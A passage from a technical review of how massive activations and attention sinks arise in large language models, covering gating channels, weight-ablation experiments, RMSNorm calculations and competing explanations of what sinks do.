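This makes it possible to look for spike channels without running the model, by computing the size of $U_k$ (the square root of its summed squared entries) for every channel and block. In the Llama models, exceptionally large values occur only in step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama-3-8B, they occur at channels 788, 1384 and 4062, where the massive activations also appear.

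The quadratic form doesn't capture the real block's dependence on the sign of $\tilde h$. Reversing the sign leaves $\tilde h^\top S_k \tilde h$ unchanged, but it makes the gate values negative, and SiLU maps these to nearly zero. A step-up block therefore responds to an input along $s_\star$ but not to one in the opposite direction.

### A single gating channel

Mao and colleagues dispute both the near-identity assumption and the idea that the trigger is a general direction. They measured how much SiLU changes the first token's gate vector in six models. If SiLU acted as the identity, the cosine similarity between its input and output and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. The table also shows the single input channel they trace the spike to in each model, and the internal units that write most of the spike. Layer numbers start at one.

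| Model | Step-up layer | Gating channel | Main units | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 310 (large positive) | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 (large positive) | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 (large positive) | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 (large negative) | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 (large negative) | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
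| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 (large negative) | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that only LLaMA2-7B roughly meets the condition. Whether the DeepSeek model meets it is debatable, but the two Qwen-based models clearly do not.

The quadratic form can still hold for the spike channels despite this failure, because the test covers all units of the gate and the spike depends on only a few of them. If most gate values are negative, SiLU changes the vector a lot, even when it barely changes the few large positive values that produce the spike.

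The theorem of Mao and colleagues in fact leads back to a quadratic form. They hold all input channels fixed except channel $i$, and let its value $x$ grow:

$$h(x) = x\,e_i + \bar h$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in channel $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\bar h$ contains the other channels. As $x \to +\infty$, every gate value with a positive weight on channel $i$ becomes large, so SiLU passes it on, and every gate value with a negative weight goes to zero. The $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ values also grow in proportion to $x$. The product grows with $x^2$:

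$$y(h(x)) = x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j + o(x^2)$$

$$\alpha_j = \begin{cases} W_{\mathrm{gate}}^{(j,i)}\,W_{\mathrm{up}}^{(j,i)}\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{down}}^{(:,j)}\rVert & \text{if } W_{\mathrm{gate}}^{(j,i)} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The vector $\omega_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, scaled to length 1, and $o(x^2)$ stands for terms that grow more slowly than $x^2$. As $x \to -\infty$, the units with negative gate weights dominate, which is why the gating channel must be large and negative in some models.

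In LLaMA-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues computed the coefficients $\alpha_j$ for each of the 2,048 input channels. For channel 894, unit 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients, and no other channel is as concentrated on one unit. The predicted output points almost exactly along column 1417 of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, which has a few very large entries, like a massive activation.

Channel 894 also stands out in the model's actual inputs. Mao and colleagues ran the model on sequences of five random tokens without a BOS token and examined the step-up block's inputs. In the sequence they show, the first token, the Czech word "stejně", had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and values below 2 in magnitude in all other channels. The block produces activations of around 400 from this input. The other four tokens had values of 0.8, −0.8, 0.3 and 1.0 in channel 894, and none of them spiked.

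They found the gating channels of all six models by comparing the average inputs of the first and second tokens and taking the channel with the largest difference. This method returns a channel whether or not it has a causal role, so the result needs a causal test. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, they fed the block random vectors from a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few values were much larger than the rest. Massive activations appeared when they swapped the largest value into channel 894, but not when they swapped it into channel 0 or 1742.

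The swap test shows that a large value in channel 894 is enough to trigger the spike, but another experiment in the same paper suggests that the spike doesn't need it. Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 of the first token with different values in ten ordinary sentences, then measured the average attention that the token received in the next layer. The token's share was 0.89 at the channel's usual value of 8.8 and stayed about the same at every value down to −2.5, including zero. It fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below.

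According to Mao and colleagues, the massive activations persist as long as the attention does. If so, the first token spikes even when its channel 894 is zero, although other tokens with a value of 1 in that channel don't. The first token's other channels must then be enough to open the gate. The gate closes when channel 894 is somewhere between −2.5 and −7.5, so the other channels seem to contribute about as much as a value of 2.5 to 7.5 in channel 894 would.

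A trigger direction with a large component on channel 894 and smaller components on other channels would explain both the swap test and the overwriting test. This fits the account of Shangwen Sun et al., with the direction lying close to one coordinate axis. The two accounts differ more in how many channels the direction spans than in the mechanism. Neither explains why training produces that direction, and neither covers models such as GPT-2, whose feed-forward blocks have no multiplicative gate.

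Different papers identify the same individual units. For LLaMA2-7B, Mao and colleagues identified units 10411 and 7890, mainly from the weights. Oh and colleagues ranked the units by how strongly they respond to a BOS token, and the same two came first. For Llama-3-8B, Oh and colleagues' top two are 2427 and 198, the pair that Mao and colleagues found in the DeepSeek model, so further training evidently did not change which units dominate.

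### Removing the massive weights

Oh and colleagues define the top-$k$ massive weights as the rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ that belong to the $k$ strongest units in the step-up layer. With $k=5$, Llama-3-8B has 40,960 massive weights, about 0.0005% of its parameters. The researchers test these weights by either setting them to zero ("zeroing") or keeping them and setting all other rows of the two matrices in that layer to zero ("retaining").

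| Model | WikiText perplexity: unmodified | Top 5 zeroed | Only top 5 kept | Mean accuracy: unmodified | Top 5 zeroed | Only top 5 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 104.57 | 10.15 | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.68 | 11,136 | 3.47 | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.41 | 1,786 | 2.47 | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

Zeroing five units reduces all three models to about chance on the question sets, even the one with 405 billion parameters. An instruction-tuned model damaged this way repeats the user's prompt. Keeping only these units does far less harm, although it removes several thousand times as many weights. In the Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, a single unit nearly restores normal accuracy, while the larger ones need about thirty.

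The experiment supports the claim that the other units in this one layer contribute little to these tests, which is narrower than Oh and colleagues' inference that pre-training concentrates on the massive weights. The other units may matter for something else, and the rest of the network, which holds nearly all of the model's parameters, remained intact. Zeroing the massive weights is also nearly the same as zeroing the massive activations, so it too gives later layers a first token unlike any from training.

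The effect varies between models about as much as it does for the activations themselves:

- Mistral-7B breaks when its top five units are zero.
- Mixtral-8x7B declines considerably only after the loss of fifty units, and doesn't break down completely. In its step-up layer, the BOS token goes almost entirely to one of the eight experts, so Oh and colleagues attacked only that one. Its strongest unit is 7310, as in Mistral-7B, which is further evidence that the two models are related.
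- Phi-3-medium tolerates the attack much better than the smaller Phi-3-mini. Oh and colleagues suspect that longer training and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, made it less dependent on a few weights.
- The Gemma-2 models lose almost nothing, even if one deletes both matrices in the layer entirely.

The Gemma-2 result requires careful interpretation because Owen and colleagues ruined Gemma-2-2B's performance by zeroing the massive activations themselves. In this model family, these activations keep growing over many layers, so deleting one layer's weights probably leaves most of their magnitude intact.

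Fine-tuning can reduce a model's dependence on these weights. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B by training small additions to its frozen weights. During training, they randomly switched off the massive weights at a rate that fell from 80% to zero. They then zeroed the top three units. With an adapter method called DoRA, the model kept an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary DoRA fine-tuning. With the more common LoRA, the gain was much smaller, from 40.4% to 47.7%. The DoRA model may have learned to work without massive activations, or its adapters may have learned to write them. Plotting the hidden state after zeroing the units would show which.

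### Why the first token

The step-up block amplifies any token whose vector points in the right direction, but this doesn't explain why the first token's vector nearly always does. In LLaMA models, a token's initial vector doesn't encode its position, because rotary position embeddings affect only the queries and keys. Being first can therefore affect a token's vector only through attention at that position.

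For the first token, attention does something unusually simple. Because the token attends only to itself, each head returns the token's own value vector, and the whole attention block reduces to a fixed linear map of its normalised input $\tilde h$:

$$F_{\mathrm{attn}}(\tilde h) = W_{VO}^\top\,\tilde h, \qquad W_{VO} = \sum_{m} W_V^{(m)} W_O^{(m)}$$

The sum is over heads $m$, with value matrices $W_V^{(m)}$ and output matrices $W_O^{(m)}$. At later positions, the output mixes the values of many tokens and depends on the text. Shangwen Sun et al. propose that the fixed map steers any first token towards the trigger direction $s_\star$.

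Their vocabulary probe supports this. Nearly every token spikes in first position in the two LLaMA2 models, Llama-3-8B (99.77% of the vocabulary), two Qwen2.5 models (98.40%) and two Qwen3 models (99.93%). The same tokens rarely spike at later positions. Most of the tokens that don't spike in first position are rare characters whose embeddings are still close to their random starting values.

Isolation also leads to an exact prediction for LLaMA-style models. If a text consists of one token repeated many times, every attention head averages identical value vectors, so the average is that same vector. This holds at each layer, so every position has exactly the same hidden state as the first and must also be a spike token.

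But the explanation is incomplete, because a linear map sends different tokens to different places and can't by itself align nearly a whole vocabulary with one direction. A component shared by all token vectors wouldn't fill the gap. Attention weights sum to one, so averaging would preserve that component and later tokens would receive it too. Averaging does weaken the part that differs between tokens, which only the first token keeps at full strength. Some nonlinear step has to turn this difference in strength into a common direction. The feed-forward block of layer 1 is a candidate in LLaMA2-7B, but Shangwen Sun et al. don't identify the step.

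In some models, attending only to itself is not enough to give a token a massive activation. Oh and colleagues found none on the first token of Mistral-7B or the small Gemma-2 models when the input had no BOS token, although that token attends only to itself. The causal mask makes the first position easy to recognise, but whether a model uses this depends on its training.

Mingjie Sun et al. suggest a further, functional reason: every later token can read a constant stored at the first position. Guo and colleagues likewise argue that the causal mask favours the first token, based on small transformers trained on an artificial copying task. But every sequence in that task begins with a BOS token, so the task can't separate the effect of the position from that of the token.

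### Why delimiters

Shangwen Sun et al. argue that periods and newlines come close to the first token's isolation by attending mostly to themselves. In their account, this happens in four steps:

1. The embedding of a delimiter is nearly parallel to the gains of the early RMSNorm layers. Its large channels therefore coincide with large gains, and its normalised vector comes out unusually long.
2. A longer vector produces a longer query and a longer key. If it is twice as long, the token's score for itself is four times as large, while its scores for other tokens only double.
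3. After the softmax, many heads give most of the delimiter's attention to the delimiter itself, regardless of the text before it. The attention block then acts on it almost like the fixed linear map $W_{VO}$.
4. The delimiter's vector turns towards $s_\star$, and the step-up block amplifies it.

This would explain how a token in the middle of a text can end up with almost the same vector as the first token. It doesn't explain why only the first period or newline spikes in LLaMA2-7B, since later ones start from the same embedding. It is also hard to reconcile with Mistral-7B, where the first period stops spiking once the text begins with a BOS token, because an extra token at the start would make no difference if delimiters ignored everything before them.

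Strong early attention to delimiters also occurs in models where those tokens never spike. Oh and colleagues plotted attention in the first eight layers of several models, and in five of them the period received a lot of attention before the sinks formed. In two of these five, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, only the first token became a sink.

The functional explanation for delimiters is that they carry little meaning, so overwriting a comma loses less information than overwriting a noun. But this can't be a strict rule, because some Gemma-3 models and Falcon-7B have massive activations on ordinary content words.

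If delimiters are suitable because they lack meaning, the training data should influence which tokens a model uses. One proposed explanation for why Llama 3.1 relies on the first token and not on delimiters is that its training data contained a lot of code, where periods and newlines are part of the syntax, so the model would lose more information by overwriting them.

The proposal is plausible but weakly supported. Meta trained LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B on the same data, but only the 7B model has massive activations on delimiters, so the data can't be the only cause. Llama 3 differs from LLaMA2 in other ways too, including a vocabulary four times as large, which changes how text with punctuation splits into tokens. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical models on different amounts of code, with several random seeds for each, and compare which tokens get massive activations.

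## Following massive activations into attention

A step-up block leaves a huge value in the hidden state of a spike token. Before each attention block, RMSNorm rescales a copy of the token's vector, and each head then multiplies that copy by its query, key and value matrices. The published numbers for LLaMA2-7B are enough to follow the rescaling exactly and the multiplications in outline.

### From four values to one vector

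Mingjie Sun et al. measured four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, which lie in two channels at two tokens. The magnitudes, in order of size, are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, so the reader has to work out which values share a token.

The ratios alone don't show which values belong to the same token. The ratios of 2,622 to 1,547 and 802 to 477 are almost the same (1.69 and 1.68), as one would expect if each pair belongs to one token. But the ratios of 2,622 to 802 and 1,547 to 477 are also almost the same (3.27 and 3.24), so that grouping looks just as consistent.

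On average over 100 texts, the largest activation is positive and the second largest is negative. The hidden states of spike tokens point in nearly the same direction, so a spike channel has the same sign at both tokens. The two largest activations must therefore be in different channels. They must also be on the same token, because otherwise the ratio between the two channels would differ about tenfold from one token to the other.

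The next table applies RMSNorm to both pairs. It uses 4,096 channels, leaves out the learned gains, and assumes a magnitude of 0.2 for all other channels. For the larger pair, the denominator is

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{2622^2 + 1547^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2}{4096}} \approx 47.6.$$

| | Token with the larger pair | Token with the smaller pair |
|---|---|---|
| Positive spike channel | 2,622 | 802 |
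| Negative spike channel | −1,547 | −477 |
| Any other channel | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| RMS | 47.6 | 14.6 |
| Positive spike channel after RMSNorm | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Negative spike channel after RMSNorm | −32.5 | −32.7 |
| Any other channel after RMSNorm | 0.004 | 0.014 |

One token's massive activations are more than three times as large as the other's, but the two normalised vectors are nearly the same. Their directions differ by about 0.2 degrees in the plane of the two spike channels. The gains multiply each channel by the same factor at every token, so the vectors' values change but still nearly match.

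Making the massive activations larger would have little effect. Shangwen Sun et al. prove that no channel can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ after RMSNorm, which is 64 here. Doubling both values of the larger pair would leave their normalized values at 55.1 and −32.5 and only reduce the other channels from 0.004 to 0.002.

The same thing happens in the running model. Mingjie Sun et al. plotted the inputs to attention in layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, and after normalisation the two spike tokens had two prominent entries, with the rest near zero. They found the same in Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm, so the effect isn't specific to RMSNorm.

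### Why many heads attend to spike tokens

Each layer of LLaMA2-7B has 32 heads, and each head's keys have a length of 128. A head computes a key by multiplying every channel of the normalised vector by the matching row of its key matrix and adding up the results. For a spike token, two rows supply nearly everything:

$$k_{\text{spike}} \approx 55.1\,w_a - 32.5\,w_b$$

Here $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows for the two spike channels, with the gains multiplied in. The other 4,094 channels have a combined length of about 0.27, compared with 64 for the spike channels, so the key carries almost no information about the word.

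Keys of this form could in principle lie anywhere in a plane, but the fixed ratio between the channels keeps them close to a single line. Shangwen Sun et al. find that the keys of spike tokens typically occupy one or two dimensions of a head's key space. (Rotary position embeddings then rotate each key by an amount that depends on its position, so the final keys of two spike tokens are not quite identical.)

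Because a spike token's key is nearly constant, the score that a later token gives it depends only on the later token's query. In a head with a sink, almost all queries must score higher against this key than against ordinary keys. LLaMA's query matrix has no bias term, so the queries of unrelated tokens can all score higher against this key only if the tokens' normalised vectors share some component.

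Shangwen Sun et al. describe the difference between heads with and without a sink geometrically. In a head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike keys than to the ordinary keys. In other heads they don't, and attention depends on the content of the tokens. The paper illustrates this with a t-SNE plot of one head of each kind. Because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances when it draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions, the plot makes the account plausible but doesn't measure how much closer the queries are to the spike keys.

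*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that in Llama-3-8B, the first token's hidden state has a much larger norm than those of other tokens, but its keys and values have smaller norms. Its attention scores are high because the angle between its key and the queries is small. RMSNorm scales every token's vector to the same norm before applying its gains, so the gains or the key and value matrix rows for the spike channels must be small.

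The scores themselves are not extreme either. Mingjie Sun et al. averaged them over all heads in each layer and found that scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative after massive activations appear, whereas scores for spike tokens are slightly positive. This is enough because the softmax exponentiates the difference. If a spike token's score is $\Delta$ higher than that of each of $N$ other tokens, its attention weight is

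$$p = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\Delta}}.$$

A gap of 6 gives the spike token 80% of the attention among 100 other tokens, but only 29% among 1,000. This may be why *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports weaker sinks in longer texts.

Tokens other than the first can also attract attention in this way. In LLaMA2-70B, massive activations form in layer 9. Mingjie Sun et al. found them on the first word and on a token "2" in a text with a copyright notice for 2024, and both received high attention scores in layers 10, 40 and 60.

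### A constant in the attention output

Mingjie Sun et al. split a head's output, the weighted sum of the values, into a part from the spike tokens $S$ and a part from all others. If token $k$ gives token $j$ the attention weight $a_{k,j}$, the output for token $k$ is

$$o_k = \underbrace{\sum_{s \in S} a_{k,s}\, v_s}_{\text{spike tokens}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \notin S} a_{k,j}\, v_j}_{\text{all other tokens}}.$$

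They computed the first part in LLaMA2-7B for "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the spike tokens are "Summer" and the first period. It was nearly identical across tokens. For four other texts, they looked at the tokens after both spike tokens in layers 3, 15 and 30. Within each layer, the first part was also very similar across texts. They show the similarity in heat maps but do not quantify it.

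This result follows from the normalised vectors. If the spike tokens have nearly the same input, they also have nearly the same value $v^*$. Let $P_k$ be the total attention that token $k$ gives to spike tokens, and $\bar v_k$ the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Then

$$o_k \approx P_k\, v^* + (1 - P_k)\, \bar v_k.$$

The direction of the first term is constant, but its size depends on $P_k$. If $P_k$ falls from 0.95 to 0.85, this bias shrinks by about a tenth, while the weight left for ordinary tokens triples from 0.05 to 0.15. A small change in the bias can therefore accompany a large change in how much a token receives from the rest of the text. Much of the disagreement about what sinks are for is about which of these two effects matters.

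### Do sinks depend on massive activations?

This chain explains how massive activations can produce sinks, but a trained model could also produce them in some other way. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues measured the BOS token's norm and the sink ratio, here the share of heads whose average attention to the BOS token is at least 0.3, in six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. The two tend to rise in the same layers, with a correlation of 0.58 ± 0.25, which is a first hint that massive activations and sinks are linked in trained models.

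Their ablation of Llama-3-8B kept the hidden states from being compressed and also prevented attention sinks. It removed the first layer's feed-forward output at the BOS token. That token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and the sink ratio, normally 0.85 to 1.0, was zero at every depth.

This is strong evidence for Llama-3-8B, although other studies place its step-up block in the second layer. If both are right, the first layer turns the BOS token towards the direction that triggers the spike, and the second layer writes the spike. The explanation of why almost any first token spikes is missing a step like this.

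*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) compares three models with different designs. For each model, Li located the layer where the BOS token's largest activation jumps most and the layer where attention to that token jumps most. Li then set the three channels with the largest activations to zero or to their median after every block, and did the same to three random channels as a control.

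| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Position information | Learned position embeddings | Rotary, on part of each query and key | Rotary |
| Jump in activations compared with jump in attention | Two layers earlier | One layer earlier | Same layer |
| Clamped channels | 447, 378, 138 | 130, 357, 966 | 788, 1384, 4062 |
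| Attention to BOS token, unmodified | 0.547 | 0.640 | 0.675 |
| Attention to BOS token, clamped | 0.550 | 0.713 | 0.049 |

The activations never jump later than the attention does. Li takes this as evidence against the idea that massive activations are a by-product of attention, an overshoot that fades in later layers. The order fits the view that the activations cause the sinks, but it doesn't prove it.

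Clamping gives a clearer answer, as it removes the sink in Llama-3-8B but not in GPT-2 or Pythia, and in Pythia the sink grows slightly. It also raises the losses of all three models from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1, whereas clamping random channels adds at most 0.18. GPT-2 and Pythia therefore depend on the clamped channels for something other than the sink.

Li calls the effect in Llama-3-8B "surgical" because attention to the token itself (0.047 to 0.044) and to the previous token (0.046 to 0.040) hardly changes. That description seems too generous, because attention to the token itself would have roughly tripled if the other attention weights had kept their proportions and grown to fill the gap.

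The entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how spread out they are, rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats. In the 128-token texts that Li uses, uniform attention would have an average entropy of about 3.88 nats and put an average weight of about 0.04 on both the BOS token and the token itself. The clamped model is close to all of these values, so the intervention seems to have flattened attention in general as well as removing the sink.

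Li attributes the difference between the models to normalisation and position embeddings. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in size, training data and the use of bias terms, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. It also uses only eight sequences per model. A sink in GPT-2 or Pythia could also depend on more than three channels.

An earlier result for GPT-2 seems to conflict with this one. Slightly scaling up channel 447 after normalisation increases attention to the BOS token almost everywhere. Both results can be true because clamping, unlike scaling, also enlarges the other channels in the token's normalised vector. If the BOS token's key also depends on those channels, they can maintain the attention sink after the spike is gone.

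Shangwen Sun et al. used different normalisation to train models that have sinks but no comparable spikes, so one trained model's reliance on massive activations need not extend to other models. This leaves the question of what massive activations and sinks do in models that have both.

### An implicit attention bias

Mingjie Sun et al. think the constant term $P_k v^*$ acts as a bias that attention needs but the architecture doesn't provide. In their view, the model creates this bias by storing a fixed vector at a few tokens and attending to them. This explains the near-identical contributions to the output, and why setting massive activations to their mean does no harm.

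One objection to interpreting the sink's contribution as a bias is that $v^*$ is small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* finds that value vectors at the first token have small norms, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) finds the same in a head of Gemma-7B. If $v^*$ is close to zero, attending to the sink adds almost nothing, so it would be an approximate "no-op" rather than a bias.

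However, short values aren't necessarily negligible. If $v^*$ is a fifth as long as an ordinary value and receives 90% of the attention, it contributes 0.18 of an ordinary value's length, while all other tokens together contribute at most 0.1. The output would be small, but the constant would still be the larger part of it.

A more serious problem for a pure bias is that $P_k$ varies. Li gives the example of induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On ordinary text, three such heads in GPT-2 put 79 to 97% of their attention on the BOS token. When Li used a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact copy, induction heads put 84 to 93% of their attention on the matching position during the copy. Such a head seems to attend to the sink by default when there is no match.

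Setting the values of the spike tokens to zero while keeping all attention weights fixed could separate the two effects. This would remove the constant but leave the reduced weight on ordinary tokens. If perplexity hardly changes, the constant isn't important. Replacing each head's $v^*$ with a constant vector of the same length but a different direction would then show whether the model relies on the original direction.

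### Global parameters and local modulators

Shangwen Sun et al. assign different functions to massive activations and sinks. Massive activations act globally, because every block between the step-up and step-down blocks receives nearly the same sparse vector at the spike tokens. Each block multiplies that vector by its own matrices, so each head gets its own constant key and value. The shared vector works like a set of parameters, though it is stored in the hidden state rather than the weights. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the ICML 2026 version of their paper, compares massive activations to "hidden global settings".

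In this account, sinks act locally, within individual heads. A head that sends most of its attention to a sink adds little to the hidden state, and Shangwen Sun et al. observe that such heads give most of their remaining attention to nearby tokens. They conclude that sinks let some heads focus on short-range patterns, such as sentence structure, even though the architecture lets every head attend to the whole text.

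To test this, they trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied which positions in the text counted towards the training loss.

| Positions in the training loss | Sink ratio | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 | 38,470 |
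| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 | 30,634 |

When the loss includes early positions, the maximum length has little effect on the sink ratio. When the loss excludes them, the sink ratio falls to 13% or less, and in three of the four cases perplexity is as good as in the standard model. This supports the claim that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts.

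The last column shows that massive activations remain even when sinks largely disappear. In three of the four models, they are eight to eleven times larger than in the standard model. Producing sinks therefore can't be their only effect, unless they are left over from a mechanism that the model hardly uses. But the experiment doesn't show what else they do, and the idea of global parameters is so broad that almost any use of a constant would fit it.

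### Limits on the mixing of tokens

Barbero and colleagues suggest that attention sinks could protect deep transformers from over-mixing. Every attention block mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the hidden states of different tokens hard to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to the sink mixes very little.

They measure mixing by how much a small change in token $i$'s initial vector changes token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers. In their notation, $v$ stands for the hidden state, and they prove an upper bound:

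$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

A path is a route that information can take from token $i$ to token $j$, with one step per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight for that step, summed over heads, plus a small amount if the information stays at the same token. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Attention to a sink takes weight away from all paths between ordinary tokens and so lowers the bound. The bound treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes the weights. Lowering an upper bound also doesn't guarantee that the true effect is smaller.

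One experiment on Gemma-7B measured how much changing a single word in the prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the other tokens. Without a BOS token, the effect was much larger and the attention maps were smoother. But Gemma-7B barely works without that token, so the larger effect could be a result of the model failing in general.

Their example of a single head is more convincing. A head in the first layer of Gemma-7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token the shortest, so the head writes a strong signal after an apostrophe and almost nothing otherwise. Since this head is in the first layer, no earlier block can have written a massive activation for it to use, so at least some sinks evidently work without one.

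The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the BOS token more than 80% of their attention on average rises from 46.0% in the model with 8 billion parameters to 73.5% with 70 billion and 78.3% with 405 billion. This fits the prediction, though larger models may simply have more heads that are idle on any given text.

The evidence on context length is harder to reconcile. Over-mixing should get worse in longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues found more sinks in models trained with longer contexts and almost none in those trained at 128 tokens. But Shangwen Sun et al. found a sink ratio of 42.1% with a maximum of only 256 positions, and far fewer sinks when they trained on late positions alone, where over-mixing should be worst.

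Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, while the other study trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Small models may need longer texts before sinks form. Even so, the drop in the larger models is hard to explain if sinks exist mainly to protect long texts.

Li measures the effect of sinks on mixing more directly. From a head's attention matrix $A$, Li subtracts the matrix in which every token attends only to the first one. Applying the remainder repeatedly can amplify differences between tokens, and its Kreiss constant $K$ gives a lower bound on the largest amplification. For comparison, Li shuffles each token's attention weights among the tokens it can attend to. In 86% of the heads in GPT-2 and Pythia, and 99.7% of those in Llama-3-8B, $K$ is significantly lower than after shuffling. Clamping the massive activations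 in Llama-3-8B raised $K$ from 1.4 to 7.4, about the shuffled level.

Li concludes that sinks dampen temporary amplification. For heads with a strong sink, this follows partly from how the measure is defined. Their attention matrix is already close to the matrix Li subtracts, so the remainder is small. Shuffling moves attention away from the first token, which makes the remainder larger. The measure confirms that sinks reduce mixing, but it doesn't show that the mixing they prevent would harm the model.

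According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, sinks suppress mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations suppress mixing between the sink token and all others. The normalisation example suggests how massive activations could do this. If most tokens attend heavily to the first word, its meaning would spread to all of them. Massive activations shrink the word's content to about 0.004 per channel, so the other tokens receive a constant instead.

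This division fits delimiters and ordinary first words well. It explains less when the input begins with a BOS token, because that token's content is the same in every text and can't leak information about the text. Most current models receive a BOS token or something similar, yet their massive activations are no smaller. One could reply that a larger constant would still be harmful, since all later tokens would receive it in every layer.

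### Compression of the hidden states

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues hold massive activations responsible for the compression of hidden states in the middle layers of many models. To measure compression, they compute the singular values of the table of hidden states, $\sigma_j$, which give the table's size along a set of perpendicular directions, and from these the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

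They prove that massive activations must lower this entropy. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS token's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all others, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the others align with it. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

In LLaMA2-7B, $M$ is about 9.3 million for the token with the larger pair. If a text has 99 other tokens and each of their channels has a magnitude of 0.2, $R$ is about 16,000. A single direction then accounts for at least 99.8% of the total, and the entropy is at most about 0.03 bits, out of a possible 6.6. In Pythia-410m, the measured entropy closely matches the bound in the layers that have massive activations.

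On this basis, they propose that a model works in three phases. In roughly the first 20% of its layers, attention is broad and tokens exchange information. From there to about 85% of the depth, massive activations compress the hidden states, and attention sinks largely stop this exchange. In the remaining layers, token norms become similar again and heads attend to specific positions, such as the previous token. They find that the norms converge mostly because ordinary tokens' norms grow, while Shangwen Sun et al. emphasise the step-down blocks that cancel the spikes.

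The theorem is correct, but it describes the table as a whole rather than what the ordinary tokens contain. A single very long row can push the entropy towards zero, even if the other 99 rows are as varied as before. Each block also applies RMSNorm before using the table. This gives all rows the same length before the gains are applied, so the BOS token no longer dominates and the bound becomes weak.

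To show that compression is useful, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of each layer. The classifiers worked best on layers between 25 and 75% of the model's depth, and the same layers did 10 to 20% better than early or late ones on 32 standard text-embedding tasks. But next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. The researchers infer that classification benefits from compressed states and that text generation needs the final phase.

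The middle layers could also be best for classification because they have already combined information from the context and have not yet specialised in predicting the next token. That would be true with or without one very long vector in the table. Computing the entropy again without the spike tokens would help to tell these explanations apart, as would running the same classifiers on OLMo-2-7B, which has no massive activations. If its middle layers are also best, compression by massive activations isn't the reason.

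## Watching them form during training

A newly initialised model has no massive activations, so they must form during training. Researchers can watch them form by running the detection procedure on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The Pythia models suit this well because their developer, EleutherAI, released 154 checkpoints for each, from step 0 to step 143,000.

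1. Choose a few texts and use the same ones at every checkpoint, so that any change comes from the weights.
2. Read the hidden state after every layer and find the spike token.
3. Record the magnitudes of all its channels along with their numbers. The largest value alone doesn't show whether one channel has overtaken another.
4. Look for the layer with the largest values again at each checkpoint, because it may move.
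5. Repeat the procedure on a model trained with a different random seed, if there is one.

### Three measures of size

McClendon and colleagues warn against confusing three measures of a spike token's vector $x$: the magnitude of its largest channel; the max-to-median ratio, which also depends on the ordinary channels; and the root-mean-square size, $\mathrm{rms}(x)$, by which RMSNorm divides the whole vector.

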